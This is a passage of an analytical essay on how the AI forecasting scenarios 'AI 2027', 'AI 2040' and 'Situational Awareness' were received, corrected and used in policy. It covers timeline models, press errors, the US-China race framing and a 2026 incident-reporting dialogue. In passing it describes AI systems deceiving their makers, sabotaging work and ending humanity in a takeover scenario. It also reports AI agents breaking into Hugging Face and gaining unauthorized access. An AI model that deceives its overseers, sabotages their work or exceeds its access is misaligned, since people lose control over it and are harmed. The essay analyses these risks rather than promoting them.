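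Kokotajlo separately put the chance that policymakers choose Plan A at 15%, and raised it to 18% after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A plan can be worth recommending at those odds, but, as with a forecast, each step it depends on makes success less likely. Verification has to work, the deal has to last through several changes of leadership, and researchers have to use the extra years well. The destruction switches are sensible partly because they limit the damage if one of those steps fails.

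### How readers received it

Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, cites the legal maxim that a jury may disregard everything a witness says if the witness lies about one important fact. He suggests that readers can likewise reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if a key premise is plainly absurd. He thinks the economic argument in *AI 2040* is weak even for someone who accepts its claims about the technology. Kokotajlo expects machines that can replace human labour to make growth so fast that governments will want to limit it, perhaps to one doubling of the economy a year, whereas economies now grow by about 3% or 4% a year.

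Pethokoukis's rule is too strong. A jury distrusts a lying witness because the lie is evidence of dishonesty, but an honest forecaster can be badly wrong about growth and right about verification. The rule holds only when the conclusion depends on the absurd premise. Plan A could still be a good idea if growth were far slower, since the case for delay rests mainly on the dangers of losing control and of a few people gaining too much power. If superintelligence itself were the absurd premise, little of the plan would make sense. Still, his reaction shows that each specific claim scenario writers add makes it more likely that a reader will find one ridiculous and stop there.

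In its *View* column, Semafor wrote that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. It also found the plan far more optimistic about the economy than critics of AI "doomers" would expect, and asked whether a hopeful message might persuade more people than fear. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped others would turn it into something more inspiring.

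Some readers engaged with the details, as the team had hoped. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* separates reasons the plan might fail by its authors' own standards from harms that the critic cares about but the plan's authors may not. A reader commenting on the launch post by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) raised a missing branch that Aschenbrenner would have recognised, in which a president takes over the AI companies because voters are frightened of AI and angry at the companies.

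Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might have put events in the wrong order. In the story, nothing very important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first, because it may be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. Scenario scrutiny should catch this kind of flaw, and it is somewhat awkward that the team noticed it only after publication. But the dated sequence made the flaw easy to see and discuss.

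Most people will never read the sequence. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi predicts that they will reduce the plan to a few sentences, such as slow AI down, make a deal with China and monitor the world's computing power. Those sentences leave out details such as the 1.5% of hidden chips. If he is right, the detail improves the plan for the people who write it and the few who study it, but most politicians hear only a short summary.

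There is no good evidence yet that officials have read *AI 2040*. The team says it consulted policymakers while preparing it, but that doesn't show that any of them read the published version. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". According to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian report that draws on the *Washington Post*, he expects an American president to panic about AI at some point and wants ideas like Plan A to be part of the public debate by then.

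On 30 September 2026, he testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. In his opening statement, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he did not mention *AI 2040*, Plan A or a deal with China. He asked for far more transparency from AI companies and for a cut, from about half to perhaps 10%, in the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research. The United States could begin both measures without waiting for China.

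## Did the year in the title represent the authors' forecast?

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's team thought 2027 was about the most likely single year for AI to overtake people at intellectual work, but that it would probably happen later. These beliefs are consistent because the later years combined were more likely than 2027. Many readers, however, took the title to mean that it would happen in 2027. An official who remembers only the title will conclude that the team was wrong if nothing dramatic has happened by January 2028.

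### The most likely year and the halfway year

A timeline is properly a spread of probabilities over years. Here is an invented one for the arrival of AGI:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 17% | 47% |
| 2029 | 12% | 59% |
| 2030 | 9% | 68% |
| Later | 32% | 100% |

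The modal year is the single most likely one, which is 2027 here. The median year is the one by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, which is 2029 here because the cumulative probability first passes 50% in that year. Someone with this forecast can call 2027 the most likely year and still give a 70% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of that year.

In forecasts like this one, the mode, or most likely year, often comes before the median. AGI can't arrive before today, but it could take decades, and those late possibilities make the median later without changing the mode.

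When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Lifland told AXRP that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

Kokotajlo, the lead author, chose 2027 because it was his median when the team began writing in early 2024. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had barely begun to train for those. He also couldn't find a benchmark that seemed likely to remain unsolved after 2027. In February 2025 he moved his median to 2028, mainly because of a forecasting argument developed by Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, so when the scenario was published 2027 was only his mode. The team considered delaying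 the story's events by a year but decided that this would take a lot of time and change none of the important conclusions.

The team disclosed this in the first footnote, and Kokotajlo mentioned it to Douthat, but a footnote does little to correct a title. On 22 November 2025, nearly eight months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a new paragraph at the opening of the website that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 was their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". By then, millions of people had started the 80,000 Hours video. Kokotajlo has said he didn't expect people to make so much of the difference between his mode and his median, which is a little surprising given that he had put the mode in the title.

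### What newspapers reported

The confusion reached the press when the team published a new forecasting model at the end of 2025. In a January 2026 post, the AI Futures Project said the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* had made substantial errors, and it also criticized the *Washington Post*.

Some of these articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. According to a headline in *Inc.*, an AI expert who had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027" was now changing his timeline. The headline was wrong even about the scenario's plot, since people survive until mid-2030 in the worse of its two endings. The *Daily Mirror* promised to tell readers "exactly how long is left", although the forecast was a spread of probabilities and couldn't give an exact date.

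A subtler mistake was to compare the old mode with a new figure that was closer to a median. In the invented forecast above, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2029, so a reporter who compared the two would announce a two-year delay even though the forecaster hadn't changed his mind. The team admits that the mistake was easy to make, because it had not presented its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

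Journalists also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. The new model's website opened with Lifland's settings, and four of the five outlets treated the dates it displayed as Kokotajlo's. Lifland's median for AGI was about four years later than Kokotajlo's at the time, so the mistake made Kokotajlo seem to have moved his forecast much later than he had. The site did label the settings as Lifland's, in the top left corner. The team has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

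The newspapers were right that the dates had moved. Kokotajlo had written in November that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that he now said "around 2030". The *Guardian*'s headline, that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity, is a fair if lurid summary. But the coverage exaggerated the size of the delay and the confidence of the original forecast.

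### The model behind the supplement

The AI 2027 supplements on timelines and takeoff (the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence) came late and mainly explained the team's reasoning, but many readers assumed that the team had calculated the year. Kokotajlo says the team would have rewritten the scenario if the timeline model had convinced them that 2027 was implausible. The model therefore served mostly as a check, and the team estimates that it spent about 5% as much effort on the model as on the scenario. One participant in the online discussion reported that people outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn this.

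The timeline supplement tries to predict when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, much faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, this is Agent-3. The simpler of the supplement's two methods starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about 15 minutes in early 2025 and had been doubling every few months. The forecasters guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need, then extended the trend until it reached that length.

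In June 2025, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist with no special expertise in AI, examined the method and its code at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The most important of the several objections concerns the shape of the curve.

The forecasters gave about 45% weight to ordinary exponential growth, in which each doubling of the length of tasks AI can do takes the same time, and about the same weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the superexponential case, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many doublings then take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the AI can do tasks of any length in less than four years.

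The superexponential curve makes the forecast date almost independent of the starting facts. When a Reddit user cut the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035. The target horizon hardly matters either. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks, an eightyfold difference. With Jurkovic's other settings, the curve passes both targets in the second half of 2026 or just before it. If METR's long-run trend continued, it would reach six weeks in 2031 and ten years in 2035.

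As titotal points out, the "exponential" half of the forecast isn't really exponential, because the model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research. Applied to earlier years, that assumption implies that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the boost from AI tools was 3% to 30%.

The supplement's second method, which the team prefers, begins by estimating when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The write-up shows a curve fitted to past scores, but the code doesn't use it. Each forecaster entered his own range of dates instead. (After publishing the critique, titotal corrected a claim that the write-up had left these dates out.)

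The AI 2027 website showed a graph of steeply rising time horizons, and both Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of it as new AI models came out, to show that the results fitted their forecast. Neither forecasting method had produced that curve. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the forecasting model used 10%. The first version of the graph also left out the two oldest data points, which fitted the curve badly.

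With only 11 data points, one can draw a curve to support almost any date. To show this, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, that put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

### What the team conceded

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, and the team paid titotal $500 under its bounty scheme. In December, the AI Futures Project published a full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), and conceded a bug in how the model calculated the speed-up from AI research. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had AI research running at about three times its normal speed, but Lifland had intended a little under twice. Fixing this bug alone made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

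The team fixed all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and a few it noticed itself. Under the simpler method with Lifland's settings, the fixes moved that median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team also apologised for the graph, in which it had since found another bug, and added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

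The team correctly argues that the change was normal for a young field and left 2027 a serious possibility, but this understates the size of the correction. Under the simpler method, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 went from more likely than not to unlikely. A reader who had trusted the scenario because of the supplement should have become noticeably less worried about that year.

The AI Futures Project has moved further from its critic on the shape of the curve. It now thinks it should have given superexponential growth more weight, and Lifland told AXRP that he gives it 90% in the newer model. His main argument is that an AI better than people at every task would have an infinite time horizon, because it could finish any task a person could, however long. An ordinary exponential never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. He also thinks 100-year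 and 500-year projects require mostly the same skills, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many unrelated things.

These arguments give a reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually, if such an AI is possible. They are much weaker evidence of when it will bend, and a bend in 2026 would have very different consequences from one in 2040. On the 15-nanosecond test, the team replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. That is fair, but it confirms that the date depends mostly on the doubling time and the 10%, and the team had little evidence for the 10%.

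They also disagree about whether anyone should use such a model. Titotal objects most to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". Lifland replies that people have to make decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. He argues that someone who goes to law school without considering AGI has in effect assumed it is far off, and that a rough model is a better basis for that assumption than no model. Both sides recommend plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, which for the team includes plans that would still work if AGI came soon.

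Outside commentators mostly accepted titotal's technical criticisms but doubted the broader conclusions. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi was grateful for the substance but thought titotal sometimes went too far in demanding that every calculation match past data. *The practical value of flawed models* calls titotal's investigation phenomenal but considers titotal much too confident about the philosophical conclusions.

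Lifland seems right that a flawed model can be better than none. But officials don't read the code, and five supplements full of graphs give the impression that someone calculated the answer. It was mostly the judgement of a few well-informed people. That judgement deserves some weight, particularly given Kokotajlo's record, but it is a different kind of evidence from a calculation.

### Later, then earlier

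The AI Futures Project has published a history of both men's medians for AGI, which here means roughly an AI that matches the top human experts at almost every intellectual task. (Kokotajlo's figure for April 2025 strictly refers to the intelligence explosion.)

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
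| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI became later by roughly two and a half years, and Lifland's by three and a half. Lifland made his July change partly because of corrections to the timeline model. These shifts are small compared with how much earlier both men's forecasts had become in previous years. Kokotajlo's median had been around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and Lifland's was still 2060 in 2021.

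AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model published with *AI 2027*. This shift was larger than the change in its makers' own opinions. Much of it came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, moved the dates earlier again in April 2026. The previous December, the team had expected METR's time horizon to double every 5.5 to 6 months. It now estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, close to the 4.5 months it had assumed in *AI 2027*. In the team's model, faster doubling brings forward the date when AI can do all coding.

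The latest revision, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), appeared in August. It combines three ways of estimating when AI will fully automate coding, one of which uses how much AI speeds up programmers instead of time horizons. This partly answers titotal's main objection, since the result depends much less on how sharply a curve bends. Using a measure other than time horizons also makes sense because, by mid-2026, the best models could complete tasks close to the longest METR could reliably test.

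The August dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, whereas the figures in the table above are forecasts of what will actually happen. If governments or companies deliberately slow down, as OpenAI did for some of its training that summer, a later arrival would not be evidence against the new forecast. Comparing the August dates with the older ones without mentioning this assumption would be a mistake similar to the one the newspapers made.

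### How the team graded itself

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and finds that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the team estimates that it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

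One of the clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but progress was "surprisingly slow". Flaws in the test may partly explain the miss. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty checks that reject correct answers.

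By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate and wrote that events were moving "about 70-90% as fast" as in the scenario.

The authors graded the scenario themselves. They know it better than anyone, and they published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction so that others can check the results. But they had to decide which predictions count and how to combine a benchmark score with a company's revenue, and their reputations are at stake. The 65% grade is at least not flattering. It also covers the least dramatic part of the scenario. The predictions for 2025 mostly concern better products and bigger data centres, so even a good score would be only slight evidence about Agent-4.

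Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters generally expected more progress in 2025 than occurred, as the *AI 2027* team did. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive predictions. The article also notes that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they differ on how much the benchmarks mean. Even fully accurate predictions for 2025 would therefore not resolve that disagreement.

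### The price of a wrong-looking date

Opponents dismissed forecasts of rapid AI progress before the team had revised its own. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a rather disappointed public, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, declared on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said that doomers had predicted a rapid takeoff in which one leading model improved itself and left the rest behind, whereas the leading companies' models actually had similar abilities. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that month that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and that events had now effectively disproved it.

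This was premature as a verdict on *AI 2027*. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are only three to nine months behind it, and the takeoff doesn't come until 2027, so nothing that happened in August 2025 could have ruled it out. But Sacks was attacking a whole family of forecasts and probably didn't need to consult any particular one. His post came months before newspapers reported the new dates, so the team's revisions can't have caused it.

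It is unclear whether the revisions did further damage with officials, but they made the scenario easier to dismiss. An official who wants to ignore it can now quote a headline saying that its author has changed his mind, without engaging with the argument that AI might deceive its makers, which doesn't depend on the year. A three-year delay would give governments more time to prepare, which is a reason to start that work.

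When forecasters honestly move a date back, they get headlines about a retreat, which gives them an unfortunate incentive never to publish a date. Kokotajlo and Lifland have responded by publishing more numbers, which is good practice but also makes it easier for journalists to mix them up.

The advances of 2026 made the forecast look more accurate but had a less visible effect on its reputation. By the time of Lifland's interview with AXRP, AI could complete tasks of about 14 hours half the time, up from what he recalled as probably two hours a year earlier. The team's dates had moved earlier and its grade had gone up. Yet in September Vance was still complaining of "doomerism", and the officials who worried about AI that summer could point to real break-ins. A Senate subcommittee did invite Kokotajlo to testify at the end of the month, so the revised dates evidently hadn't prevented him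 from getting a hearing. The invitation may have had more to do with his years at OpenAI and the recent incidents than with anyone's view of his accuracy.

The team took the same risk with the title of *AI 2040*. The year is when superintelligence arrives if governments adopt a plan that Kokotajlo thinks they probably won't adopt. Anyone who reads it as a forecast will conclude that he now expects superintelligence more than a decade later than he did.

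## Did the race with China crowd out the warning about losing control?

An official who remembers the wrong date for *AI 2027* may still have understood its warning, so taking the wrong warning from it would matter more. In both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, people build machines they may not be able to control while competing with China. A reader could worry about the machines, about China or about both. American politicians on record talk mostly about China, but they did so before either document existed, so this alone doesn't show that the documents drew attention away from the risk of losing control.

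### Which claims came back

The two documents make roughly the same four claims. The last column of the table shows how these claims appear in statements by Vance, other American officials and the US-China Commission.

| Claim | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* | On record in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may advance very fast | Superintelligence arrives about a year after AGI | Superintelligence arrives about a year after a superhuman coder | Rarely, and without dates. Sacks rejected the idea |
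| Nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people | The problem is unsolved but solvable | The failure to solve it drives the plot | Mostly as a principle that humans should stay in charge |
| Rivalry raises the danger | China might win, and a close race leaves no time for safety | Fear of falling behind keeps an untrustworthy system running | Often, but mainly as the danger that China wins |
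| Government must act | It should guard the laboratories' secrets and run a national project | No specific proposal, but officials' choices decide the ending | Support for faster development, with some testing of models |

Rivalry with China can raise the danger because China might win, or because the fear of losing might make everybody careless. Aschenbrenner argues both, while in *AI 2027* most of the damage comes from carelessness. Washington has mostly kept the argument that China might win, which favours going faster. Commissioner Kuiken's answer to Axios about loss of control, for example, returned to the subject of China.

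Of these speakers, only Vance says he has read either document. So most of the last column shows what officials believe, but not what they learned from Aschenbrenner or Kokotajlo.

### The dispute over the lesson of AI 2027

In 2025 the blogger SE Gyges argued that *AI 2027* had backfired because readers took it as a recommendation, and as a cautionary tale about competing with China instead of one about building AI unsafely. The arms race supplies the conflict for most of the text, which one of its authors had rewritten to be more entertaining. In Gyges's view, only someone who already cared a great deal about AI safety would finish this techno-thriller thinking that safety was the main point.

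Gyges wrote that if the authors wanted the White House to take a pause seriously, they appeared to have failed completely. As evidence, Gyges cited Vance's reply when Douthat asked about a pause, in which Vance wondered whether China would stop too.

Gyges also complained about the plot of AI 2027. China's AI is misaligned in both endings, while America's turns out well in one. OpenBrain's American competitors hardly feature, and in the hopeful ending the President gives their computing power to OpenBrain. As a result, keeping humanity safe and making sure America wins start to look like the same thing.

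This complaint is partly right. In AI 2027's race ending, the American system is as misaligned as the Chinese one, and racing ends in extinction for both countries. An attentive reader should conclude that whether the first superintelligence is aligned matters more than who builds it. But the hopeful ending depends on an American lead. OpenBrain can delay for a few months only because DeepCent is behind and has far less computing power. A reader who prefers that ending could reasonably decide that America needs a bigger lead, which is close to what Aschenbrenner recommends.

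Kokotajlo and colleagues had said that the scenario was not a recommendation, and they wrote in a footnote that they hoped the events they described wouldn't happen. This is good evidence of what they meant, but Gyges's charge was about how readers interpreted the scenario.

Another participant in the discussion saw the exchange with Vance as a success. Washington had been competing with China for over a decade, and its default response to any new technology was that America must beat China. It would be remarkable, then, if a single piece of writing had led a vice president not to dismiss a pause and to ask a sensible question about whether China would join it. One reply was that policymakers who have to choose between pausing and beating China will never choose the pause, so a story that offers them that choice might make them more resistant to regulation.

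Vance's few sentences are too little evidence for either reading. Douthat brought up the pause, so Vance's answer shows only that he didn't reject the idea when a friendly interviewer suggested it. By September 2026 he was rejecting calls to slow down. His answer also doesn't show that *AI 2027* taught him to worry about China, since he had championed American leadership in AI in Paris two months before it came out. The outcome he feared, Americans enslaved to Chinese AI, doesn't happen in either of the scenario's endings, which is weak evidence that he already had the fear before he read it.

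His question was also fair. *AI 2027* doesn't explain why China would agree to stop, and the team didn't offer an answer until *AI 2040*, 15 months later.

A record of what Vance thought about a pause before he read the scenario would help decide between the two readings. If an aide's notes from early 2025 showed that he had ruled one out, his uncertainty in May would look like progress. If he had been open to a pause and then became less so, Gyges would have a much better case. An interviewer could also ask Vance what happens in the scenario if America keeps racing. If he had absorbed the warning, he would say that America's own AI kills nearly everyone, but he might not if he remembered the scenario as a thriller about China.

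For readers in general, an experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give one group the published scenario and another a version in which OpenBrain's closest rival is a second American company, then ask both groups what the main danger was and whether they would support a pause. If the Chinese rival made readers more afraid of China and less worried about losing control, that would support Gyges. The researchers should include congressional staff, who probably have firmer views on China than the public and might react differently.

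### Did Aschenbrenner help to create the race?

Some critics of *Situational Awareness* go further and think Aschenbrenner is helping to create the rivalry he describes. Their argument uses the idea of securitisation, in which someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something, usually the nation, that is grave enough to justify exceptional measures. Securitisation works only if the audience accepts that claim.

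*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) applied this theory to the essay six weeks after it came out, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Deogin argues that security depends partly on how people see a danger, and gives the example of a power station near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the power station, but if a missile from the same place killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility.

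Deogin draws on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears at the University of Toronto. Sears studied ten attempts to have an issue, such as nuclear weapons, the ozone hole or climate change, treated as a threat to all of humanity. According to Deogin, Sears found that these attempts failed when the great powers couldn't agree on the common danger and concentrated on the threat from one another. In the 1940s, for example, plans for international control of atomic energy gave way to the fear of losing an arms race. Efforts on biological weapons and the ozone hole were at least partly successful.

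Deogin thinks Aschenbrenner chose the framing with the worse record, national security. By Deogin's count, Aschenbrenner mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. He uses "existential" seven times, three of them about a race with China and only one clearly about the danger AI poses to humanity. He also writes as if a government project is bound to happen. If officials believe him, they may start one, and China may respond with its own. Deogin adds that security officials can easily think they are in a race when they aren't. The Manhattan Project, for instance, carried on after Germany's bomb effort had failed.

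The word counts are weaker evidence than they look. Aschenbrenner gives a whole chapter to controlling superintelligence, but he calls the subject "superalignment", which a count of "humanity" or "existential" would miss. Deogin has better evidence of Aschenbrenner's priorities in a passage about his greatest worry, which is that China or another adversary could steal an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion.

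It is harder to show that the essay fuelled a race. Deogin wrote too soon to observe any effect on policy, and accepts that governments already tended to treat AI as a route to national supremacy. The United States was restricting chip exports to China before Aschenbrenner published, and the Commission's later proposal for a race to AGI shows little sign of borrowing from him. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement made a similar complaint to Fortune, saying many people in the movement were annoyed with Aschenbrenner for promoting a race that becomes "a self-fulfilling prophecy". These critics may be right that he made a race easier to justify, but nobody appears to have measured how much.

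### Aschenbrenner's case for a democratic lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the rivalry is real and that a large lead for America and its allies is the best hope of making superintelligence safe.

Aschenbrenner begins with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. It lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would squeeze decades of weapons research into a few years. He expects China to compete by building power stations faster than America and stealing American algorithms.

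He calls the hope of an international treaty on safety "fanciful", because either side could gain so much by cheating. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built a few more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, both governments would be strongly tempted to start a secret crash programme, and each would know that the other was tempted too.

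He thinks a lead helps because the leading country can use some of it to work on safety. With a two-month lead, America would have to rush through the intelligence explosion, but with a two-year lead it could pause for six months to check its systems and still be well ahead. It could also move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

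Aschenbrenner's case for racing includes a plan for slowing down, and the ability to slow down is one of his main reasons for wanting America to lead. An official who remembers only that America must lead has forgotten that reason.

The plan depends on a government being willing to give up part of its lead. Deogin doubts that one would, because officials who had spent years treating every month as vital would find it hard to give up six of them, and might go on thinking about supremacy even with a big lead. This seems to me the weakest part of Aschenbrenner's argument, since officials would have to be frightened enough to build the lead and then calm enough to give some of it up.

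A lead large enough to leave time for safety might also provoke China to attack before it receives the offer. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome even a nuclear deterrent, and Deogin points out that this would give a country losing the race a reason to attack first. Aschenbrenner himself writes that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", at least initially.

Deogin is less fair in saying that Aschenbrenner gives no substantive reason for rejecting a pause or an international project. Aschenbrenner's argument about cheating is one, and anyone proposing a treaty has to deal with it. Deogin's own answer is that AGI would be so expensive that few countries could build it, and those few might be able to watch one another closely enough. That depends largely on how well governments can find hidden computing power. The AI Futures Project later tried to solve this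 problem in *AI 2040* with a plan for tracking down chips.

### What the author, the summary and the reader each changed

The warning about losing control probably got lost because *Situational Awareness* gave it less emphasis than the race with China, because some people who relayed its argument left the warning out, and because some readers already had other worries.

Scott Aaronson praised the essay in a blog post also called *Situational Awareness* (Aaronson, 2024). He observed that Aschenbrenner worries about AI running amok, but much more about AI obeying authoritarian regimes. Some of Aaronson's readers found this strange, and one asked what it would mean for the free world to prevail if AI systems will soon be running the world. Aaronson agreed that this was perhaps the most fundamental objection to the essay. He replied that AI could plausibly help bad people destroy the world decades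 before it could decide to do so by itself, which would make the rivalry the more urgent problem.

But Aschenbrenner openly called control an "unsolved technical problem" in his chapter summaries, which BMann Consulting's *Article: Situational Awareness* reproduces. Whether others repeated the warning depended a good deal on the writer and what the writer thought would interest readers. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Summary of Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, lists controlling superhuman AI as a difficult but probably solvable problem that deserves a lot of resources. The ten points in Axios's newsletter left out loss of control. On Lawfare, Kannegieter opened his critique with Aschenbrenner's claim that the free world's survival is at stake.

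People who passed on *AI 2027* tended to emphasise the danger from the machines. Douthat opened his interview with Kokotajlo by asking whether people would merge with a machine god or "be destroyed by our own creation". The 80,000 Hours video also mentions extinction in its introduction. Vance told Douthat that he had skipped the podcast, so the interview can't have shaped what he took from the scenario, although a staff summary could have.

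Readers' existing beliefs are the simplest explanation for most of the statements on record, since Vance and the Commission were already concerned about China. Kennan had similar trouble when officials interpreted his idea of containment in military terms.

Aaronson came to fear that this would happen to Aschenbrenner. He told Fortune that the essay had reached Washington when people who wanted to accelerate AI, such as Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen, were gaining influence. Even if Aschenbrenner didn't believe America should speed up at all costs, Aaronson said, the essay "will be used by people who do".

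There is little public evidence that accelerationists have used Aschenbrenner's essay, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that the government's looser export controls don't fit it. If accelerationists did take his advice, they took the part about speed and ignored much of the part about keeping technology from China. This suggests that officials chose whatever suited policies they already favoured.

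Authors still bear some responsibility for what readers take from their work, because they can often predict it. Deogin quotes an anonymous scholar who said Aschenbrenner could have made a large impact or a positive one, and chose the large one. That is rather harsh, since nobody knows whether an essay that put humanity first would have done any good, or whether officials would have read it.

### The US-China dialogue of September 2026

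Rivalry hasn't completely displaced concern about control. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, which both appear in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are worded very similarly. The main difference is that Washington calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, while Beijing calls it AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

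Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed AI agents behaving uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). Loss of control was on the agenda, but in a more limited form than in *AI 2027*. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an AI cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital.

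Those incidents leave damage that both governments can see, unlike Agent-4's subtle sabotage. A channel for reporting incidents would do little about a system like Agent-4 unless somebody had already caught it. The White House statement also doesn't specify which incidents count or who would run the channel.

Trump and Xi spoke about AI differently. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Xi said that AI must develop "always under human control". Xi's remark sounds closer to the warning in *AI 2027*, but like Vance's remarks on the subject, it states a principle without explaining how anyone would keep control.

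VOA describes the two countries as racing for supremacy while building a hotline in case something goes wrong. Aschenbrenner also combined competition with a deal, but he wanted America to offer the deal once it was clearly winning. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. The talks therefore came earlier than Aschenbrenner recommended, and they require much less of either side.

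No public evidence connects the dialogue to *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*. The attack on Hugging Face that July, which VOA cites as an example of the risk, gave both governments a more immediate reason to talk. McGuire thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the summit's limited results.
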